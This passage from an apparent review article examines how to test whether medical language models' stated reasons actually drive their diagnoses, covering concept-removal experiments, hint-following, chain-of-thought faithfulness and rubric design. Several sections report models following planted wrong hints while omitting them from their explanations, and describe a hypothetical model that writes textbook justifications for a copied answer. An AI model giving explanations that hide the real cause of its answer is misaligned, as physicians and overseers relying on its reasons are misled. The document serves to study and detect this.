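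The models could write new reasoning after each redaction, so the test shows whether an answer depends on the quoted finding, but not whether the written steps helped produce that answer.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar experiment with six models, most of them small, and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers removed the mention of one concept at a time and asked again. Their score is

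causal faithfulness = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

An answer's score is the share of its cited concepts whose removal changes the answer, so three out of five gives 0.60. The average score was 0.233, with 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this difference the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

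### Clues that can replace one another

A model can score low even if it used the findings it cited. Suppose the young woman with chronic diarrhoea has four clues to coeliac disease: anaemia, late first menstruation, a brother with the disease, and an itchy, blistering rash that often accompanies it. A model combines the clues by Bayes' rule, starting with odds of coeliac disease of 1 to 10 and multiplying them by five for each clue. The numbers are invented, and the clues are assumed to be independent.

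| Clues left in the case | Odds of coeliac disease | Probability | Model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5 to 1 | 98% | Coeliac disease |
| 3 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% | Coeliac disease |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | Coeliac disease |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% | Something else |
| 0 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% | Something else |

Any two of the four clues are enough for the diagnosis, so removing one never changes the answer. The model therefore scores 0 out of 4 even though it used every clue correctly, and so would a physician who reasoned the same way.

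Sound diagnoses often rest on several findings that agree. This is probably more common in exam questions, because their writers tend to include enough clues to make one answer clearly the best. Neither study gave the altered questions to physicians, so nobody knows what score someone reasoning soundly would get on them.

Researchers can detect this kind of dependence by removing several clues at once. In the example, the model keeps its diagnosis after losing any two clues but not any three, so a test that removed at most two clues would still miss the dependence. A second model might diagnose coeliac disease in every young woman with diarrhoea and cite the four clues without using them. It would also score zero when the clues are removed one at a time, but it would keep its diagnosis when all four are removed.

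Removing all the cited clues together takes only one extra version of the case. If the answer then changes, at least one of the clues mattered, but finding out which ones takes more versions. Four clues can be removed in 15 combinations, and five in 31.

**Answer probabilities.** Researchers can also track how probable each answer is. For some models, they can see the probabilities of the possible next words, including each answer letter. In the table, the probability of coeliac disease falls with every clue removed, even while the diagnosis stays the same.

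For other models, researchers can ask the question many times and count the answers, but this is less sensitive. With 30 repeats, a fall from 98% to 93% means about 28 answers of "coeliac disease" instead of 29 or 30, which could easily be chance. A model that always reported its leading diagnosis would show no fall.

### Answers that change when nothing is removed

The removal test can also make a concept seem to have affected the answer when it didn't. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Bolla and colleagues measured this variation by asking every question ten times. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways while keeping its content. The table compares how often the answer changed in each experiment.

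| Model | After removal of a cited concept | After a plain repeat (at least) | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |

The figures for plain repeats follow from the paper's measure of consistency. If 92% of a model's runs give the same answer, two randomly chosen runs will differ at least 8% of the time.

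On average, rewording changed the answer 22.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as removing a cited concept did. A rewording may accidentally lose a detail, so some changes may have been justified. For OpenBioLLM, plain repetition could account for nearly the whole score. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma changed their answers much more often after a removal than after a repeat or a rewording, which is evidence that they used some of the concepts they cited. The comparison with plain repeats holds only if the removal runs used the same random sampling as the repeats.

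Instability could also produce the correctness paradox. Models tend to have lower confidence in the answers they get wrong. If the cited concepts had no influence, and a model repeated its correct answers 90% of the time and its wrong ones 65% of the time, the scores would be 0.10 for correct answers and 0.35 for wrong ones.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Models scored higher on questions they answered less consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions where fewer than 70% of its runs agreed. Very consistent answers may come from a stable shortcut, as Bolla and colleagues warn, but a model with several good reasons for an answer would be just as consistent and would also score low.

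Repeating the unaltered question shows how often the answer changes without any edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this in a method for explaining models' behaviour outside medicine. They collect 30 responses to the original prompt, edit the prompt, and measure how much the rate of the behaviour changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. In their tests, they count an edit as effective if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by 15 or less.

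**Concepts that are not in the question.** The worked example in Bolla and colleagues' paper describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", but neither appears in the printed description of the patient. "DiGeorge syndrome" is the model's own diagnosis, and "hypoparathyroidism" restates the answer option it chose, a low level of parathyroid hormone.

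The description therefore contained nothing to remove for these two concepts, yet the paper counts both as having caused the answer. Of the other three, only removing the heart defect changed the answer. Leaving out the two untestable concepts would lower the score from 0.60 to 0.33.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. They conclude that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, although its reasoning remained similar in meaning. The low overlap between models may therefore come largely from differences in wording.

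### Hints that an explanation leaves out

Researchers can also add something to a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the same 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 followed it in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%, and the models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

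Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint 51% of the time, while the other two models almost never mentioned it. The researchers found the mentions with a text search, which may have missed subtle ones. The search also covered only the explanations given with the answers, so it would have missed any mention in reasoning text that a company keeps hidden.

Following the hint can be reasonable, since a model could take it as an answer key or an instruction. Leaving the hint out of the stated reasons is more worrying. If a referral letter already calls an illness pneumonia and the model simply accepts this, a physician who reads the model's reasons for the diagnosis needs to know that the letter was the main one.

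Mentioning a hint did not stop Claude from following it, which is a reason to score the two separately. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with misleading prompts, separately scores accuracy, whether a model acknowledges the hint, and whether it resists the hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues, the benchmark covers seven hint conditions, and no model did well on both safety and performance.

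A less explicit cue had almost no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B. On new questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answer, but this omission is not a sign of unfaithfulness, because the position hardly influenced the models' choices.

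The same trick lowered the accuracy of two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, by as much as 36% in a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that MedQA questions may be easier.

### The dispute over reasoning traces

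Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is not enough to explain a model's answer. They consider a trace a faithful explanation only if the answer depends on its steps and the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer. They also expect the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, because the model may actually have reasoned badly.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments that plant an answer in the prompt as a hint. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers' reliance on reasoning traces is therefore a concern. In a survey that used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 21.7% depended on the traces being faithful. Among the medical papers, which were also checked by hand, the figure was 14 of 35.

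Some of their other evidence is weaker. In one example, a model gives 12 × 12 = 144 as the reason that the square root of 144 is 12, and it still answers 12 after researchers delete that step. Barez and colleagues conclude that the step had little causal effect, and they attribute this to redundant routes inside the model, where one can take over when another is blocked. But a step may still have contributed to the answer even if another route could have replaced it, just as each of the four clues to coeliac disease did.

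In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of the argument. They accept that traces often omit hints but say this may make a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any readable account of it must leave things out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on general knowledge and reasoning questions. At least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the hint test. They then replaced the unfaithful traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Where the answer changed, the trace had contributed to the original answer even though it did not mention the hint.

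A further analysis separated the part of a hint's effect on the answer that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. Traces that never mentioned the hint still carried some of its effect. In a medical case, a senior colleague's suggestion of lupus might lead a model to write at length about a rash and dismiss the evidence against lupus. That text would help produce the diagnosis without mentioning that the suggestion had prompted the focus on the rash.

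Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. Given 16 traces in which Gemma-3-4B had followed a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one mentioned the suggestion was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

The figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one trace. If each trace mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when p is about 13%. For the other two models, this chance stayed below 50%. Sampling more traces also made little difference when the hint was in hidden formatting or was a mark beside the suggested option.

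The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want other tests used alongside traces. Barez and colleagues would still use traces, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. They differ mainly on whether an explanation that omits an important cause can be called faithful. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the trace irrelevant. But a trace that omits the one thing that reversed the diagnosis misleads a physician under either definition.

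Task difficulty may also matter. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models depend more on written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. The models in Afolabi and colleagues' study answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so they may have depended less on their written steps than they would in harder cases.

### What readers of an explanation can judge

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating GPT-5 highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well, including for trustworthiness. The GPT-5 replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

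The physicians saw only the text, so their ratings measure plausibility and medical quality, although the paper describes them as an assessment of faithfulness. They reported silent corrections, where a reply contains an error that is not carried into its conclusion, in at most 3.3% of ratings for any model. A reply based entirely on a hint could pass this check if it contained no visible contradiction.

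An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. A physician could check the textbook argument against the patient. They warn that the same argument could hide a systematic error in how the model finds its answers.

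### Can a model predict its own answers?

Another approach is to ask the model what would change its answer and then make the change. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models this way on mathematics, programming, safety and fairness tasks. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten tries and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the statement would change their answer.

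Raw accuracy can make such predictions look better than they are. In Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, always predicting "no change" would have been right about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that always makes the same prediction. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect.

Training improved the predictions of three open models. Zeng and colleagues then tested whether each model had special knowledge of itself by checking whether it predicted its own behaviour better than another model did. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though a different pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was predicting its own behaviour.

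*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion after comparing models' predictions about their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in when a user objected, with what they did in nine evaluations. Predictions were equally good when the questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description did.

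Some earlier results suggest that models have some self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting features of its own responses from 32.6% to 49.4%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models could, even more capable ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings with the negative ones. A model may predict itself well because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its answers as to produce them, without observing how it reached a particular answer.

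A physician might ask a model which finding would have changed its diagnosis. The answer is worth testing but is weak evidence by itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had models propose edits to the input that would reverse their own predictions, and found these proposals unreliable. Telling the models to first predict how they would respond to each edit made little difference.

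### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the steps directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified copy of the model from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped which features activated which others to produce an answer.

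One prompt described a woman 30 weeks into pregnancy with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. This is a sensible way to check for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure. Features associated with pre-eclampsia were active inside the model, although the prompt did not name the disorder.

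The map showed that pregnancy influenced those features most, followed by blood pressure and then, more weakly, the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. Such a map can show that several findings contribute by different amounts, which removing one finding at a time can miss.

The map came from the simplified copy, so the researchers tested it on the real model by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The model's written rationale had also named pre-eclampsia, so in this case the stated diagnosis was one of the causes of the question.

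Another of their medical examples was less clear. A 45-year-old man had gradually worsening breathlessness and ankles that swelled by evening, and the model's output was a question about chest pain. The rationale it gave was that chest pain would change the diagnostic approach and the urgency. The researchers could not tell from the map whether the question came from comparing how likely chest pain was under the competing diagnoses, or only from the association between chest pain and heart disease.

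Lindsey and colleagues chose simple, textbook cases and traced the model's choice of a single word or phrase rather than a long argument. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They caution against taking the example as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

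Newer tools for reading a model's internal activity do not yet solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's response and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of three such tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. These tools could only read the activity, whereas Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features and observed the effect on the answer.

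## Test designs that separate correct from justified diagnoses

A model can do well on any one of the tests described so far without reasoning soundly. It can use a shortcut to name the right disease, pad its response to collect rubric points, or write good reasons that had no effect on its answer. A test of whether a diagnosis was justified therefore has to combine several measurements. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a rubric for one part of such a test, scoring the model's written response.

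### The proposed rubric

The rubric has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, handling of uncertainty, clinical safety, and communication. Raters score each applicable part of a domain from 1 (absent or harmful) to 5 (exemplary). They use a key that physicians write for each case before seeing any responses. The key lists the decision point, the information a model must seek, the acceptable alternatives, and the errors that would endanger the patient.

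Raters may use only the evidence available at the decision point, and they judge how a model gathered evidence separately from how it interpreted that evidence. Suppose a model's questions to the young woman with chronic diarrhoea leave out her family history, so her brother's coeliac disease never comes up. The model loses points for information seeking, but its summary of her illness can still earn full marks if it accurately reflects the information the model had.

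A model that does not request an essential piece of information in time scores at most 2 out of 5 for information seeking, however many other useful questions it asks. A reasonable request counts even if the simulated patient cannot answer it.

Raters also flag any response that recommends a contraindicated treatment, omits an essential safety step or delays urgent care for too long. Good scores elsewhere cannot offset the flag, as they could in the rubric's optional total, where safety counts for 10% on diagnostic tasks. A response with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.6. The absence of a flag means only that the rater found none of the errors listed in the key.

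Nobody has tested the rubric's reliability, validity or practical usefulness. The cap of 2 is a design choice not based on data. Jiang and colleagues note that a related tool for assessing trainees achieved only fair-to-good agreement, even among trained examiners. They recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 vignettes before any large study.

### Five design commitments

Jiang and colleagues' review of existing rubrics, which was revised in October 2026, sets out five commitments for a scoring system of this kind. These are still plans. For example, one commitment is to turn the rubric's descriptions into yes-or-no items for automated grading, but the rubric still uses five-point scales.

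The reason for using yes-or-no items comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which attributes much of the disagreement between model graders to vague criteria combined with rating scales. According to the review, breaking the criteria into yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among 12 graders by 0.45. Graders can still agree on a mistake, so each item should cover only one thing.

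When a record covers a period of time, a later entry may replace an earlier one, as when a scan rules out a suspected clot. The scoring should therefore also check whether a model keeps events in order and recognises which information is out of date. The review found no existing benchmark that tests whether models recognise outdated information.

Jiang and colleagues also want every study that uses automated grading to report agreement corrected for chance and to check whether the order of the answers affects the grader. They cite the audit by Norman and colleagues, in which the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was largest on MT-Bench. On the other two benchmarks it was about 24 and 10 percentage points, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the task.

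The remaining two commitments are to score completeness separately from correctness and to give critical items more weight. Failing a critical item also caps the total score, regardless of points earned elsewhere.

### Covering a topic and getting it right

*Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that a score for factual accuracy doesn't measure what the model left out. A checklist of topics can reveal omissions, but not errors in what the model wrote about those topics.

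*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between coverage and correctness. Its 11 tasks come from nine fields and include writing clinical notes and giving a diagnosis with reasons. Each task has a checklist that experts designed or validated. If one item is the cause of a patient's anaemia, an answer covers the item by naming any cause, but is correct only if that cause matches the expert's answer.

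The study measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of items where the expert's answer contains everything the model wrote, and recall is the share where the model's answer contains everything the expert wrote.

The models covered more than 67% of the checklist items, but the highest average F1 score was 26.8%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Coverage and F1 had a weak positive correlation, though the correlation was negative on one task, summarising companies' sustainability reports. On the diagnosis task, F1 scores ranged from 15.1% to 46.0%.

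The 11 models date from early 2025 or before. An item fails on recall if the model omits any part of the expert's answer, so the low scores reflect incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. The results still support separate scores, because an answer can cover most of the expected topics and still be unreliable on many of them.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines completeness and correctness in one score. Missing content earns zero and a contradiction earns a negative score, so a cautious answer ranks above a confidently wrong one. Jiang and colleagues prefer two scores because readers can't tell from a single number whether a model omitted something or got it wrong.

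### Which items do models miss?

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested whether models miss important items more often than trivial ones. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 scoring criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The researchers gave the scenarios to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

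| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% to 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% to 41.7% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority. But the contrast rests on only ten trivial criteria, and the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 and 4 as on the critical ones. Whether a criterion tests format may explain more of the pattern than its clinical importance does. Every model met all five style criteria and seven of the eight for following instructions, but only 28.5% to 42.3% of the reasoning criteria.

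The low percentages also reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a scenario only if the three models' average score was below 0.60. One scenario, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, asthma and twins, supplied 38 of the 108 critical criteria, and all three models missed 33 of those 38. The published counts imply that each model met between 43% and 64% of the critical criteria in the other four scenarios.

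The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain fell from 1,240 to 680 in a patient admitted with heart failure, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis and did not use the trend. In the pre-eclampsia scenario, they treated the patient's asthma as ruling out the blood pressure drug labetalol, when the key required them to weigh the drug's benefits against the risk to her breathing. They missed this criterion even though they had identified the danger. In a third scenario, about a ruptured aorta, the critical step was to state that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped during transfer, which a checklist of things to do would easily omit.

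An unweighted checklist would count each of these failures the same as a formatting error. This supports using weights and caps, though the study is too small to show how often models neglect what matters most.

### Correct too early

A model can also guess the right disease before the evidence supports it. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a test that counts such a guess as an error. It reveals 1,050 published cases one finding at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or chooses one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case. The researchers marked the earliest point at which the findings rule out all but the correct diagnosis.

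With reasoning mode off, seven models gave between 24.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 99.1% (Qwen3-8B) of their answers before the evidence was sufficient. With reasoning on, all seven answered early in at least 94% of cases, and accuracy fell in six of the models. Such a large increase in nearly every model may reflect how the models interpreted the instructions as well as their clinical judgement. When the researchers postponed the early answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

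The marked point is a demanding standard because physicians often have to act before they can exclude every alternative. Three language models chose the point, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 211 brain and spine imaging cases, uses a standard closer to clinical practice. It records when a model's leading diagnosis first becomes good enough, and when the model has also seen every scan that physicians labelled essential. The time between these points measures how long the model had a good enough diagnosis without the evidence to justify it.

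### A chest-pain case from start to finish

The following evaluation is an illustration with an invented patient and invented scores. It combines the methods above with those from earlier sections.

Before testing any model, physicians write two versions of a case. In both, a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure has had severe chest pain and sweating for two hours. In the original version, he is having a heart attack. The pain built up over several minutes and spread to his left arm, and his blood pressure is the same in both arms. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows minor changes. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal at first and clearly raised three hours later.

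The key lists four essential findings: the history of the pain, the blood pressure in both arms, the ECG and the repeat troponin. A scan of the aorta, the body's main artery, can replace the arm pressures. It also lists five reasons that a good explanation must contain. Four concern the essential findings, and the fifth is what would still make a scan of the aorta necessary.

In a request-based test, the model sees only the opening description and has to ask for everything else. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) used a language model as a gatekeeper that had the whole case file, answered specific requests and refused vague ones. The same method works here, and the gatekeeper would refuse a request for "all the blood tests".

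In one design, the model lists up to four diagnoses after each test result, with probabilities that add up to 1, as in *DDx-TRACE*. The model's score is the total probability it gives to diagnoses the answer key accepts, minus the total it gives to any others, so giving probability to unsupported diagnoses lowers the score. The key accepts heart attack, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the aorta), a clot in the lung, and inflammation of the sac around the heart.

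**The changed case.** In the second version, the patient's pain was tearing, worst at onset, and moved to his back, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm. The correct diagnosis is now aortic dissection. The ECG and troponin results stay the same, because a dissection can also damage the heart. The model must also recommend immediate treatment. Drugs that prevent clotting are standard for a heart attack but can kill a patient with a dissection, so recommending them triggers the safety flag.

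**Removing the evidence.** Starting again from the original case, the evaluators remove the findings the model cited, first one at a time and then all together. They supply the remaining findings as a fixed list, so the model cannot request a substitute, and record how far its estimated probability of a heart attack falls. They also repeat the unaltered case to see how much the answer varies by chance.

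A language model grades the explanations. To check this grader, two physicians mark a random sample of the explanations without knowing which model wrote each one or what the grader decided.

Four imaginary models take the test:

- The sound reasoner uses all four essential findings.
- The shortcut user diagnoses a heart attack whenever troponin rises.
- The list padder requests every available test and mentions everything it can think of.
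- The fluent rationaliser copies the ambulance crew's suspected diagnosis and then writes a textbook justification. The physicians carelessly left this note in both versions, and the crew was right each time.

| Part of the test | Sound reasoner | Shortcut user | List padder | Fluent rationaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the original case | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Essential findings requested | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
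| Information seeking (1 to 5) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| List of diagnoses (−1 to 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dissection on the list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Required reasons, marked by the grader | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Required reasons, marked by physicians | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claims that are true and supported | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Diagnosis in the changed case | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
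| Safety flag | No | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of heart attack, all findings | 90% | 97% | 40% | 90% |
| Lowest probability after one removal | 64% | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| Probability after removing all cited findings | 30% | 30% | 20% | 90% |

All four models diagnose the original case correctly, so accuracy on that case alone cannot separate them.

The model that uses the shortcut does well when evidence is removed because it relies on the troponin result it cites. Its reasoning is unsound even though its explanation is faithful. The changed case reveals the unsound reasoning, as does the model's failure to collect details about the pain or compare the arm pressures.

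The list padder gives 40% of its probability to shingles and kidney stones, which reduces its list score to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The grader credits it with all five reasons, but the physicians reject two because the model mentioned the findings without connecting them to a diagnosis.

Only removing the evidence exposes the model that rationalises fluently. It gives the same diagnosis just as confidently without the four findings, so something else in the case must be producing the answer. Changing the case so that the ambulance crew's guess is wrong would show whether the model is relying on that guess.

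The sound reasoner keeps its diagnosis when any one finding is removed, as in the earlier example with four clues to coeliac disease, but the changes in its probability show that it used the findings. It starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The pain, ECG, troponin and arm pressures multiply the odds by 1.5, 2, 5 and 1.4, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Removing the troponin result lowers the probability to 64%, while removing any one of the other findings instead leaves it at 82% or more.

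A single total would hide most of these differences, because the fluent rationaliser's total would be very close to the sound reasoner's. One case also cannot show whether a model's probabilities are accurate, so the shortcut user's 97% earns the same score for the list as the sound reasoner's 90%. Checking the probabilities takes many cases, in which diagnoses given a probability of 90% should be correct about 90% of the time.

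### Cost and disagreement

The chest-pain test needs eight versions: the original, the changed case, four single removals, one joint removal and the misleading ambulance note. With 30 repeats of each, every model must answer 240 times. Physicians' time is the greater obstacle. For *DDx-TRACE*, five physicians produced 430 sets of annotations for 211 cases, and a further review followed. One checklist in *ExpertLongBench*, for summarising legal cases, took experts more than ten hours. A practical compromise would be to use simple scoring for many cases and reserve the full procedure for a few dozen in which a mistake would be dangerous.

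More physician time does not guarantee agreement on the answer key. Ismail and colleagues cite the MedHELM benchmark, in which the intraclass correlation between clinicians' ratings was only 0.43. *DDx-TRACE* left 20 of its 211 cases out of its experiments because disagreement persisted after senior physicians had reviewed them. Leaving out such cases makes the key more reliable but removes patients for whom judgement may matter most.

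In the chest-pain case, some physicians would scan the aorta of any patient with severe pain and high blood pressure, while others would first compare the blood pressure in both arms. The key can list both approaches as acceptable. If physicians disagree about whether a step is essential, missing it should not trigger the cap, and the evaluators should report the item separately.

### When the test becomes training material

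Ismail and colleagues wrote new scenarios about invented patients so that the scenarios could not have been in any model's training data. They also suggest using the criteria that models fail as training material, which might improve the models but would spoil those criteria as a test. A model trained on the chest-pain key could learn to request blood pressure in both arms for every patient with chest pain without learning how to use the result.

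Other tests use cases that are more accessible to the public. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* took its 304 cases from a journal's published case series, and the *DDx-TRACE* data set is public.

Keeping the cases and keys private would help, but outsiders could not check them for errors such as the ambulance note. An independent organisation could hold most of the cases, publish a sample with its keys, and retire each case after use. Paired cases make replacement easier, because physicians can change the decisive findings in an existing case instead of writing a new one.

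### Measuring patients' outcomes instead

Some would skip these tests and run a trial comparing patients whose physicians use the model with patients whose physicians do not. A trial could provide direct evidence of benefit to patients, which a rubric score cannot, and it would avoid most disputes about what counts as good reasoning.

Serious diagnostic errors are uncommon, so a trial needs many patients to detect a reduction in them. Suppose physicians miss a dangerous condition in 1% of patients and using the model lowers this to 0.5%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 patients in each group. By the time the results were available, the developer might have replaced the model, and the hospital would then need a way to judge whether they applied to the new one.

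Outcomes can also be good when the advice is bad. In the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, clinicians adopted some of the harmful recommendations, but follow-up found no injured patients. A physician may catch an error, or the patient may recover despite it.

A trial measures the average effect on the patients it enrols. If few of them have an aortic dissection, the trial provides little evidence about whether the model mistakes dissections for heart attacks. The changed chest-pain case could expose that error before the model advises on a real patient. Hospitals could use such tests to decide whether a trial is safe to start and which errors to watch for during it.
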